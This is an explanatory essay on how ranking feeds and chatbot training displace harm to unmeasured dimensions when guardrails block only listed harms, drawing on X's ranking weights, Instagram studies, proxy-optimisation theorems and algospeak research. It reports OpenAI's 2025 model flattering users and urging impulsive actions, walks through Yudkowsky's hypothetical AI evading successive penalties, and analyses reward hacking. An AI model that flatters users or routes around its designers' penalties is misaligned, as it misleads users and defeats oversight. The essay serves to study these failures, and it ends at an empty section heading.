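# How ranking systems and chatbots shift to unmeasured harms when only listed harms are blocked

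## What it means for an optimiser to route around a guardrail

A social media feed and a chatbot in training are both optimisers, processes that search for whatever scores highest on an objective set by their designers. A feed's objective is mostly engagement, such as clicking, watching, liking, commenting or sharing. A chatbot's objective is partly users' approval of its answers. Engagement and approval are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what designers or users want, and a tactic that harms users can score well on either. Designers usually respond by adding a guardrail to the objective, which is a rule, penalty, filter or metric threshold meant to prevent a particular harm. The guardrail blocks one tactic but leaves the original objective in place, so the optimiser may move to a similar tactic that the guardrail doesn't cover. Displacement is a rise in one harm that happens because designers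 constrained another.

If a feed's owner bans posts that encourage eating disorders, filters remove those posts, and the ranking replaces them with whatever else holds the attention of a teenager who worries about her weight. Much of that may be permitted material that does similar damage. Instagram's feeds have at times looked like this. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal study by Meta, Instagram's owner, of posts with prominent chests, buttocks or thighs, explicit judgements of body types, or content about disordered eating. Instagram did not ban such material, although parents, teenagers and outside experts had told Meta it was potentially harmful, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers in the 2023–2024 school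 year and then sampled what they saw over three months. For the 223 teenagers who said Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, these posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others, according to 段's Chinese-language summary of the Reuters story.

Meta's researchers stressed that this was a correlation and that some of the teenagers may have looked for such posts. The reported figures also come from a single period. They show a harm not listed in any rule, but not whether the ban on worse posts had anything to do with it.

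### How a feed ranks and how a chatbot learns

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its recommendation code, so outsiders can trace how it handles a post. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe four stages. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. Machine-learning models predict how the user would react to each post. Filters, which run before and after the ranking, remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. The last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

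The ranking itself is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action, such as replying, and each w is the value that the platform puts on that action. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's own judgement. X published its current weights in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026) lists them in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*: copying a post's link counts for about 20 points, a reply 5, a follow 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.

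Suppose the models predict a 20% chance that a user likes a post, a 2% chance that they reply and a 0.5% chance that they copy its link. Each prediction adds 0.1 to the post's score, for a total of 0.3. The reactions are interchangeable, so a post that few people would reply to can make up the loss with likes. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility.

Platforms add quality terms to this sum. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, defines a quality metric as a score for an item that doesn't depend on who is viewing it, such as a toxicity, nudity or spam score. The full formula often has hundreds of extra terms. If a classifier recognises the invented post as encouraging disordered eating and subtracts 0.2, the post's score falls to 0.1. A tamer version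 that gets a tenth less of every reaction but passes the classifier scores 0.27 and takes its place in the ranking.

A feed searches existing posts afresh at every visit, whereas a chatbot's search happens during training and its results carry into every conversation until the next update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model already trained on text, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the model's responses, much as the weights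 in a feed shape its ranking.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after launch. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

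### Who does the searching

Content producers are optimisers too, alongside the ranking model or the chatbot in training. They see which posts reach a large audience and make more of the same kind. They can do this without access to the code, but access helps, and Hutchinson presents X's weights as a guide to what to post. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding at Facebook that people abroad, including in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American identity-based pages. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn high engagement. X treats producers as opponents who optimise against its systems. When it opened more of its code in August 2026, it withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the company did so because bad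 actors could use the information to get around those systems.

The company that owns the product also searches, by trying many changes and keeping those that raise its metrics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something: the terms in the ranking formula; the metrics that decide whether a feature launches, usually after a test of one or two weeks; team goals over six to twelve months; and company-wide goals such as daily users or revenue. A tactic that the ranking formula penalises can return as a new notification or video format that passes its launch test, if the test does not record the harm.

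OpenAI's April update went through such a selection. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update. This could happen without anyone wanting a flattering chatbot. Likewise, a page owner in Kosovo may care only about traffic, and a ranking model has no intentions. Judging a guardrail therefore requires knowing which of these searches it constrains. A filter in the feed doesn't stop producers from making the next variant, and it doesn't change the launch test.

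### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, named the general problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Suppose X is the best option by some criterion, and designers add a penalty P that they believe excludes everything bad about X. Yudkowsky argues that the next-best option may then be the one most similar to X that does not trigger P, because whatever made X score well is probably also true of similar options. How far the optimiser moves depends on how quickly the score falls around the blocked option, and a formal model can make this precise.

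His example is an AI whose objective is to produce human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers give it more computing power, which lets it consider more plans, and the best one it finds is to give people heroin. They notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units for doing so. The best plan is now to give people cocaine. They penalise the drugs on the official schedules, and the best plan becomes inventing a drug that isn't listed. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they extend the penalty to machines, it plans to pay humans to do it instead. They penalise all involuntary dosing, and the plan becomes an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After they penalise persuading people to take drugs, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage and all seems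 well. Its abilities then grow until the programmers can no longer edit it, and its best plan is to alter human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

The programmers have built a list of guardrails, each of which prohibits one pattern. Each guardrail works for a while. In Yudkowsky's general form of the story, optimising the penalised objective first produces something acceptable, and trouble returns when the range of options widens. The AI in the example has to become more intelligent to gain new options. A feed's ranking system doesn't, because producers add new options every day.

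Yudkowsky argues that the problem is foreseeable under three preconditions. One is that the search serves a fixed criterion, so that when one option is blocked it can find a similar one that satisfies the same criterion. A feed meets this condition between changes to its formula. Platforms change the weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed after Twitter's 2023 release, but a change may have little effect. X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5 between its 2023 and 2026 publications, yet when Li and Gao put the new weights into their simulation, the order of posts stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.995. A chatbot meets the condition during reinforcement learning, while the reward signals stay fixed. Between updates it produces the behaviour that training selected, and it can shift further only in the next round of training.

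Routing around a guardrail also requires a domain too varied to describe fully. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Nobody can check every possible image, caption and video that might make a teenager dislike her body. Answers in conversation are as varied. A penalty on flattery would still leave a chatbot free to endorse a user's anger, which OpenAI counted as part of the same failure. Even a guardrail that looks exact can be evaded. X's code can drop posts older than 48 hours, and the system records each post's age without error, but a producer can post old material again under a new date.

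The remaining precondition is that the designers have no complete specification of value. Chess is also a rich domain, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers need not patch it move by move. Feeds have no comparable definition. 404 Media quotes a study of X in which users' stated values correlated negatively with the values in the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify. Asking users directly is only a partial solution. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models for predicting answers to survey questions about posts typically reach a correlation of around 0.2 with the real answers. OpenAI calls the choice of reward signals a difficult question and says that each signal has its quirks. Yudkowsky notes that with a full specification, one instruction to avoid low-value results would replace the whole list of prohibitions. Whether a system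 could learn such a general rule from the listed prohibitions is a separate question.

Paul, a commenter on the page, doubted that the problem would matter much for advanced AI, because he thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise something subject to ad hoc penalties. The design looked "totally doomed" to him. He may be right about advanced AI, but commercial feeds already have nearly this design. They maximise a sum of predicted reactions, minus some penalties, and apply some filters. Still, Yudkowsky's case rests on an argument and a thought experiment. His one real-world example is that people often respond to a new law by barely complying with its letter, and he gives no data for this. The preconditions give reason to expect a shift, but finding out whether one has occurred in a given system requires measurement.

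### Displacement and its lookalikes

Displacement is a causal claim, so supporting it requires measuring the second harm before and after the guardrail by the same method, and comparing the result with what would have happened without the guardrail. The usual comparison is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get the change. The claim is stronger if the second harm rises soon after the guardrail is introduced, and rises more among users who used to see more of the blocked material. Three other situations can produce the same pattern in the data.

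The harm may have been there all along. When a kind of harm to users is an unmonitored dimension, meaning that no guardrail names it and no metric in use records it, its first measurement can look like an increase. The Instagram figures fit this explanation as well as they fit displacement. To decide between them, Meta would have to sample posts that similar teenagers saw before the relevant ban or filter and label them by the later study's criteria. A share near 10.5% in the old sample would count against a shift.

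A detector may also miss cases of the harm that the guardrail names. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, reports in *Dangerous by Design* that Instagram recommended accounts which explicitly promoted anorexia and bulimia, some with goal weights as low as 77 pounds, although Instagram says it removes posts encouraging both. Those accounts are the listed harm, so the remedy would be better enforcement. To tell whether the detector or the list is at fault, people can check a sample of the surviving posts against the written rule. If most of them break it, the detector is at fault. If most comply and still do damage, the list is too short. Producers can make this distinction harder to draw by disguising forbidden posts until the classifier passes them. That is routing around a guardrail, and it may result directly from the guardrail's introduction, but the harm is still the listed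 one.

The count of an unmeasured harm may also rise because people are using the product more. If total viewing grows by a tenth and the mix of posts stays the same, harmful views also grow by about a tenth. Guardrails can contribute to this growth. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer quality terms. Cunningham and colleagues report that this group was more active than other users after a month, with about 0.4% more post views, but less active after two years. So after two years the users with more guardrails were using the product more, and their raw count of some other harm could have been higher for that reason alone. Comparing rates per thousand views avoids this problem, because a general rise in use leaves the rate flat. A general rise also increases the counts of unrelated harms as well as the suspected one.

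Even a holdout can give misleading results when producers are the ones finding ways around a guardrail. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the long-running experiments with chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers, not on producers. A holdout test of a guardrail has the same limit. If producers respond to the guardrail by making a new kind of harmful post, those posts also reach users in the holdout, so the difference between the holdout and other users will understate the shift.

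## Predicting where the pressure will go

A holdout can reveal displacement only after a guardrail has launched. Before that, designers have to predict it from what the objective rewards and what the guardrail doesn't block. Economists and computer scientists have built small mathematical models for this purpose. The models are far simpler than any feed or chatbot, but they predict what happens to anything the objective omits and identify when blocking one harmful tactic raises the total harm.

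### What happens to anything the proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Utility, U(s), measures how good a state s is for people and rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that also rises with each attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. The designers can't write down all of U, so they give the optimiser a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L, and rises with each of those J. The optimiser then changes the state step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum.

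By their Theorem 1, if the state settles at some point s*, then every attribute k that the proxy doesn't mention ends at its floor, s*ₖ = bₖ.

To prove this, suppose the process had settled while an unmentioned attribute, such as the well-being of a feed's users, was still above its floor. The optimiser could lower well-being slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on it. This would free resources, because every attribute uses them, and the optimiser could use them to increase a mentioned attribute, such as revenue. The new state would be possible and would score higher on the proxy, so the process could not have settled where it did.

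This argument requires well-being to compete with revenue for resources, but it doesn't require the optimiser to have any information about well-being. If contented users stayed longer and clicked more, lowering well-being would reduce revenue, a case the model's cost function excludes. Real feeds are probably mixed. The Facebook experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe suggests that quality competes with activity over weeks and supports it over years. An attribute is most exposed when it competes with the objective within the period over which the company judges success.

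### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality (meaningful interactions), diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Because a value of −3 uses as much of the limit as a value of 3, the optimiser gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero, and zero can serve as the floor.

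In the best possible state, revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being are all 5, which reaches the limit (4 × 5² = 100) and gives a utility of 20. An optimiser that maximises revenue plus engagement quality uses the whole limit on those two. Each reaches 7.07, diversity and well-being fall to 0, and utility is 14.1.

Utility can rise before it falls. To use invented values, the feed might start as a chronological list with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. If the optimiser shifts resources evenly, utility climbs to 20 as all four attributes pass through 5, and then drops to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility also grows at first, levels off and then falls. If the company ran a launch test during the climb, it would judge the change a success even if it could measure utility perfectly.

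Now suppose the designers notice the loss of diversity and add a guardrail that holds diversity at 5. That uses 25 of the 100 units and leaves 75 for the rest. Revenue and engagement quality settle at 6.12 each, and utility is 17.2.

| State of the feed | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological start (invented) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
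| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy maximised, no guardrail | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity held at 5 | 6.12 | 6.12 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Diversity held at 5, well-being at 1 | 6.08 | 6.08 | 5 | 1 | 18.2 |

The guardrail recovers a little over half of the loss. With it, the feed that started at 16 ends up better than it began instead of worse. Well-being, which nobody named, still falls to zero. Adjusting the diversity guardrail further adds almost nothing, since even the best setting, about 5.8, gives a utility of only 17.3. Holding well-being at just 1 raises utility by much more, nearly a full point, and uses only 1 of the 100 units. In this example, the improvement that uses the least resource is always to restore a small amount of whatever the optimiser has removed completely. This follows from the squares in the resource limit and may not hold elsewhere.

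The guardrail can cause displacement partway through optimisation, though not at the end, when well-being is zero with or without it. Suppose the company stops optimising once revenue and engagement quality reach a target of 6 each, which uses 72 units. Without a guardrail, splitting the remaining 28 units evenly leaves diversity and well-being at 3.7 each. With the same target and diversity held at 5, only 3 units remain, and well-being can be at most 1.7. The extra resources for diversity come from well-being, which is unprotected. Total utility falls from 19.5 to 18.7, so the guardrail makes the feed worse overall, even though it helps when the company maximises without a target.

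### Whether the loss has a limit

Zero is a mild floor. In Theorem 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when optimising an incomplete proxy can make people worse off without limit. They say that optimisation is u-costly if it eventually leaves utility at u or lower. The theorem links two statements and proves that each implies the other:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
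- For every u, every incomplete proxy of the kind described above and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

A compact set is closed and bounded. Here the condition means roughly that changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than u. The other requirement is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. When the compactness condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. They prove that, under two technical assumptions, the condition holds if each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows.

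A smaller example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how the floor matters. Utility is happiness p plus beauty q, the resource limit is 2^p + 2^q ≤ 20, and the proxy is p alone. With a floor of 0 on beauty, the optimiser ends with p at about 4.25 and q at 0, for a utility of about 4.25. With a floor of −10, it lowers q to −10, which frees only enough resources to raise p to about 4.32, and utility drops to about −5.7. The optimiser gives up ten units of beauty for about 0.07 units of happiness because the proxy omits beauty.

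Neth uses the example to argue that the theorem's condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm when floors are high. A world that starts with 2 of each attribute has a utility of 4, and maximising happiness alone raises it to 4.25 because the floor limits the losses. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. Most people would accept that a bad proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

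The criticism applies to the four-attribute feed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the feed meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but its cost function doesn't rise with every attribute once values are negative. The loss therefore stops at 14.1, which makes the feed a poor example of unlimited harm, though it still illustrates Theorem 1 well.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. For the four-attribute feed, the highest utility with well-being at zero is 17.3. Any feed that starts above 17.3 with some well-being will therefore end up worse, and no guardrail on diversity can prevent it. The condition is sufficient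 but not necessary, because the chronological feed, which starts at 16, doesn't satisfy it and still ends up worse when there is no guardrail.

Designers can use Actual Balance without knowing the utility function. They only need to ask, for each attribute missing from both their objective and their list, whether the product would be worse than today's if that attribute were as bad as possible and everything else were as good as possible. If so, the attribute needs protection. The test works only for attributes that somebody has thought of. Neth's results, like the theorems, concern the long run and include no estimate of how quickly a feed or a chatbot reaches it.

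### When one harmful tactic replaces another

Theorem 1 covers valued attributes that decline for lack of attention. Designers who ban a harmful tactic face a slightly different problem, because the effort that went into the tactic must shift to something else. The following example is invented for illustration.

An optimiser divides one unit of effort among three tactics, so x + y + z = 1. Tactics x and y harm users and tactic z is harmless. For instance, x might be posts that encourage eating disorders, y permitted posts that judge people's bodies, and z cookery videos. The engagement they produce is

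E = 3√x + 2√y + √z

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on a tactic gains less than the one before. At the maximum, moving a little effort from one tactic to another must gain nothing, so 3/√x = 2/√y = 1/√z. The shares are therefore in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1, with x getting 9/14 of the effort (64%), y getting 4/14 (29%) and z getting 1/14 (7%).

The designers then ban x and leave the objective alone. The same reasoning gives y and z shares in the ratio 4 : 1, so displacement raises y from 29% to 80%. Whether users are worse off depends on how harmful y is. Suppose each unit of x does 1 unit of harm and each unit of y does w units. Total harm was 9/14 + (4/14)w before the ban and is (4/5)w after it, so the ban increases total harm only if w is greater than 1.25.

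| Harm of y relative to x (w) | Total harm before the ban | Harm after it, if no effort moved to y | Actual harm after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.57 | 1.60 |

If designers ban the worst tactic first, w is below 1 and the ban reduces total harm, though displacement makes the reduction smaller than expected. With w at 0.5, a designer who assumed that effort on y would stay the same would predict an 82% fall in harm, but the actual fall is 49%. The ban increases total harm only when the replacement is clearly worse than the original. This can happen if designers ban the tactic that is most visible or most embarrassing to the company instead of the most damaging one.

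For each unit of effort the ban removes from x, 4/5 goes to y and 1/5 to z, so harm rises if 4/5 of a unit of y does more damage than a whole unit of x. This sets the threshold, which is 1 + c²/b² for engagement of the form a√x + b√y + c√z. If the banned tactic is more effective (a larger a), more effort moves, but the threshold stays the same because it depends only on the strengths of the remaining tactics, b and c.

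One of those options is the harmless tactic, z, and a ban is safer when z is more engaging. If z were as engaging as y, so that c = 2, the freed effort would split evenly between them, and total harm would rise only if y were more than twice as harmful as x. Designers who can't list every variant of y may still be able to raise c, for example by finding more of the harmless posts that a particular user enjoys.

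How easily one tactic can replace another also matters. Suppose engagement were 3x + 2y + z, with no diminishing returns. The optimiser would put everything into x and, after the ban, everything into y. Total harm would rise if y was even slightly more harmful than x. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) contains a matching result about people who change their features to satisfy a classifier. If their total effort is a plain sum, they work on a single feature. If each further change to a feature takes more effort than the last, they spread their effort over every feature that helps. At the other extreme, two tactics may depend on each other. A ban on misleading headlines may also reduce the number of empty articles behind them, because few people would open those articles without such headlines.

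The number to estimate before a launch is therefore the share of freed effort that will go to harmful substitutes. A feed's owner can rerun past rankings without the posts a new filter would remove and ask people to label the posts that replace them. The rerun leaves out producers' responses, so it may underestimate the shift. It also assumes that total effort stays the same. In the example, the ban cuts the highest possible engagement by 40%, from 3.74 to 2.24. Some producers might then give up, which would reduce both tactics.

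### Paying for measured work

Economists studied this kind of reallocation long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may make more items of worse quality or mistreat the machines.

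In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can pay only for what it can measure. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the cost to the worker of additional effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. For teachers, the best bonus for measured skills is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the benefit of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the benefit of a little more effort on higher-level thinking. C₁₂ is positive if the tasks are substitutes and negative if they are complements, and C₂₂ is how quickly additional effort on higher-level thinking becomes harder. If the tasks are substitutes and the unmeasured one is valuable, the bonus should be small, and can even be negative under the formula. If they are complements, rewarding the measured task also helps the other, so the bonus should be larger.

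Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze an extreme case of this. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those. They prove that the best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put no effort into the rest, while a contractor paid a fixed sum is willing to divide the time as the homeowner prefers.

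This suggests that companies could reward the measured quantity less strongly instead of adding guardrails. However, the proof assumes that contractors do some work without being paid extra for it, which has no equivalent in a ranking model. If the model's weights were all zero, it couldn't sort anything, and the company would need another rule, such as chronological order. The assumption fits content producers better, as many people post with no prospect of reward.

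Their model of bans is closer to a guardrail, and it includes a case with no displacement. An employee divides the day between paid work and private activities, such as personal phone calls, and the employer can ban an activity but can't limit it. The employee continues each private activity until another minute of it is worth no more than a minute of paid work. Every minute of paid work earns the same amount, however much the employee does, so banning one activity doesn't change the stopping point for the others, and all the freed time goes to paid work.

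The example with tactics x, y and z behaves the same way if the harmless tactic, z, has a constant return. Let engagement be 3√x + 2√y + 2z. The shares are 9/16 for x, 4/16 for y and 3/16 for z. After a ban on x, y stays at 4/16 and z rises to 12/16, so total harm falls whatever the value of w. A harmless tactic can absorb all the freed effort if its return doesn't fall with use. A feed comes close to this when a user will happily watch any number of football clips, but not when only a few subjects hold the user's attention. The same guardrail could therefore cause strong displacement for one group of users and none for another, and an average over all users would hide the difference.

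Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be better to ban a more valuable activity than a less valuable one. In one of their cases, a private activity is worth more than another at every amount of time spent on it, but the employer should ban it because the employee would spend far too long on it. The choice of what to block should therefore take into account how much of a tactic the optimiser will choose. If the ranking would fill the feed with a type of post that does slight harm per view, that type may deserve a guardrail ahead of one that does more harm per view.

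Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt this theory to AI systems. Employers can rarely tell how each aspect of a worker's behaviour affects measured performance, but developers can compute how a reward model (the model that scores a chatbot's answers during training) responds to each aspect of an answer. Wang and Huang define a distortion index for each aspect of quality:

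D = λ × (reward weight ÷ true weight) + (1 − λ)

The reward weight is how strongly the reward model responds to an aspect, and the true weight is how much the designers care about it, which they can estimate by asking experts or users. λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward, rather than the designers' real aims, drives the system's behaviour. For an aspect that the reward ignores, the index D is 1 − λ, its lowest possible value. If raters struggle to tell unwelcome truths from pleasing errors, user satisfaction has a high index and accuracy a lower one, which predicts sycophancy.

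Wang and Huang claim that, when all aspects are equally easy to produce, the system puts too much effort into any measured aspect with an index above 1. That isn't generally true. In one counterexample, three aspects have equal true weights, λ is 0.5, and effort has square-root returns as before. If the reward weights are 2, 10 and 0, the indices are 1.5, 5.5 and 0.5. The aspect with an index of 1.5 should get a third of the effort but gets only 7%, because almost all the effort goes to the aspect with an index of 5.5. Developers should compare the indices with one another rather than with 1.

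The index is also least informative about unmonitored dimensions. Every aspect that the reward ignores has the same value, 1 − λ, so the index predicts neglect but not which aspect will be neglected most. Wang and Huang also haven't tested it in experiments. It can help find overweighted rewards, but predicting which unlisted tactic will grow still requires estimating how well each one serves the objective.

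A more sophisticated scoring formula may not help much either. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) shows that if some reasonable scoring rule can lead people to improve themselves instead of gaming the evaluation, a weighted sum can too. If no weighted sum of the available signals rewards good posts over bad imitations, designers should look for different signals.

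### Proxies that leave nothing out

The objectives discussed so far all omit something, but Neth points out that a proxy can fail in other ways. It may depend on everything people value but combine it too simply, for example by adding two attributes without weights when one matters much more. It may also measure something people don't value but that usually occurs alongside something they do. Theorem 1 still applies in this second case, because the proof only requires the proxy to rise with whatever it measures. The theorem has no implications for a proxy that depends on every attribute, because no attribute is left out that could fall to its floor.

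Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, analyse such complete proxies. Their "tradeoff proxy" rises with every attribute that people value, as true utility does, but may exchange one attribute for another at a different rate. They prove that the result can still be very bad. When the possible states are bounded, a tradeoff proxy that drives utility down to a given level η or below exists if and only if utility is η or less somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

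Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and the AI has accurate data on both. At one end of the frontier, the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and customers get no satisfaction at all. Some objective that rises with both meals and satisfaction is highest at exactly that point.

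The four-attribute feed has frontier states of this kind. The worst puts all 100 units into one attribute, which reaches 10 while the others are at 0, for a utility of 10. Omitting diversity and well-being from the objective gives a utility of 14.1, so including every attribute does not guarantee a better outcome.

Cross and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that such proxies exist, not that they are likely. Estimating the likelihood would require knowing which proxies designers or training processes tend to produce, which their model doesn't include. The feed shows roughly how large the error has to be. Suppose the proxy is a weighted sum of all four attributes, with revenue weighted too heavily and the others equally. If revenue has twice the weight of each other attribute, utility is 18.9, close to the best possible 20; if it has ten times the weight, utility is 12.8. The complete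 proxy becomes worse than the one that omits two attributes when revenue's weight is about 6.5 times the others'.

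## Removing content: how producers and communities adapt

When a platform removes posts, hashtags, groups or accounts, most of the optimisers that respond are people. Producers want to keep their audience, and part of the audience wants to keep finding the material. The same harm may stay on the platform under a new name or spelling, a different harm may replace it, or the same harm may move to another site. Only the second case counts as displacement onto an unmonitored dimension, because the other two still involve the harm that the rule covers. The platform's metrics no longer record a harm that has moved to another site, however.

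Researchers disagree about whether removal works. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of 25 interventions between 2015 and 2023, describes earlier findings as mixed, and *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that scholars have reached no consensus on removing accounts. Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. One may count posts on the platform, another engagement with those posts, and a third the same users' activity on other sites, so they can reach different but correct conclusions about the same ban.

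### New spellings for banned words

After Instagram banned some of the hashtags used to share posts promoting eating disorders, users changed the spelling. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) describes a study of these variants by Stevie Chancellor and other researchers there. Posts under the respelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts by the larger community of people with eating disorders. The headline continues "It Makes It Worse", but this comparison can't establish that, because people who follow a tag through several respellings are probably the most committed members, and their posts may have been darker than average before the ban too. Researchers would have to follow the same people from before the ban to find out whether it made their posts worse, or whether total harm rose or fell.

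Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, examined over two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that variant spellings became more frequent over time. The tags in their title show how small each step can be, as in Yudkowsky's story of the penalised drugs. The growth may also have causes other than evasion. Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive spelling helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders, so some of the growth might have happened without a ban.

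TikTok users call this kind of coded language algospeak. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) lists its main forms, including numbers or symbols in place of letters, emojis, and sound-alikes such as "leg booty community" for the LGBT community. As that example suggests, people also use codes for harmless speech that they expect a filter to catch. This also happens in posts about eating disorders. TikTok blocks the tag #ana, short for anorexia, and redirects anyone who searches for it to mental health resources. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) counts how often ten tags that evade such blocks appear with mainstream ones. Added together, its figures show that just over half of the uses were alongside #recovery. The misspelling #anarecovry appeared with #recovery in 55 of 61 uses, while another tag did so in fewer than 10 of 39.

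*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise the descriptions of videos with respelled tags, and most of the summaries mention recovery. Some producers may add recovery language as a disguise, and summarising their own descriptions wouldn't reveal this. Even so, a platform can't measure harmful posts by counting respelled tags, and if it blocks every variant, it will also cut off people who are trying to get better.

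Coded language may explain less of the surviving harm than its inventiveness suggests. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examines 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the short-video apps Douyin and Kwai. At least 11% had coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech. Annotators don't recognise every code, so the true share may be higher, but up to 89% of the videos had none. Those videos reached teenagers because detectors missed them or because no rule covered them, and a better detector of respellings would not have stopped them. Producers also have little reason to disguise posts that are rarely removed. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right sounds on TikTok, found that very little hateful content disappeared, even when the hate was explicit in the audio or text. The researchers suspect that TikTok relies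 too much on users to report it.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a trade-off in disguising words, because a word altered enough to escape detection becomes harder for readers to understand. Producers can get around this limit by using images or ordinary words with coded meanings. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes pictures of animals that stand for frailty, and an ordinary word in a caption that tells insiders to post their height and weight in the comments. These signals change quickly. K-pop imagery, for instance, was less commonly associated with pro-eating disorder content before the early 2020s, so a detector trained on older examples would probably miss it.

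### Fewer posts and as much engagement

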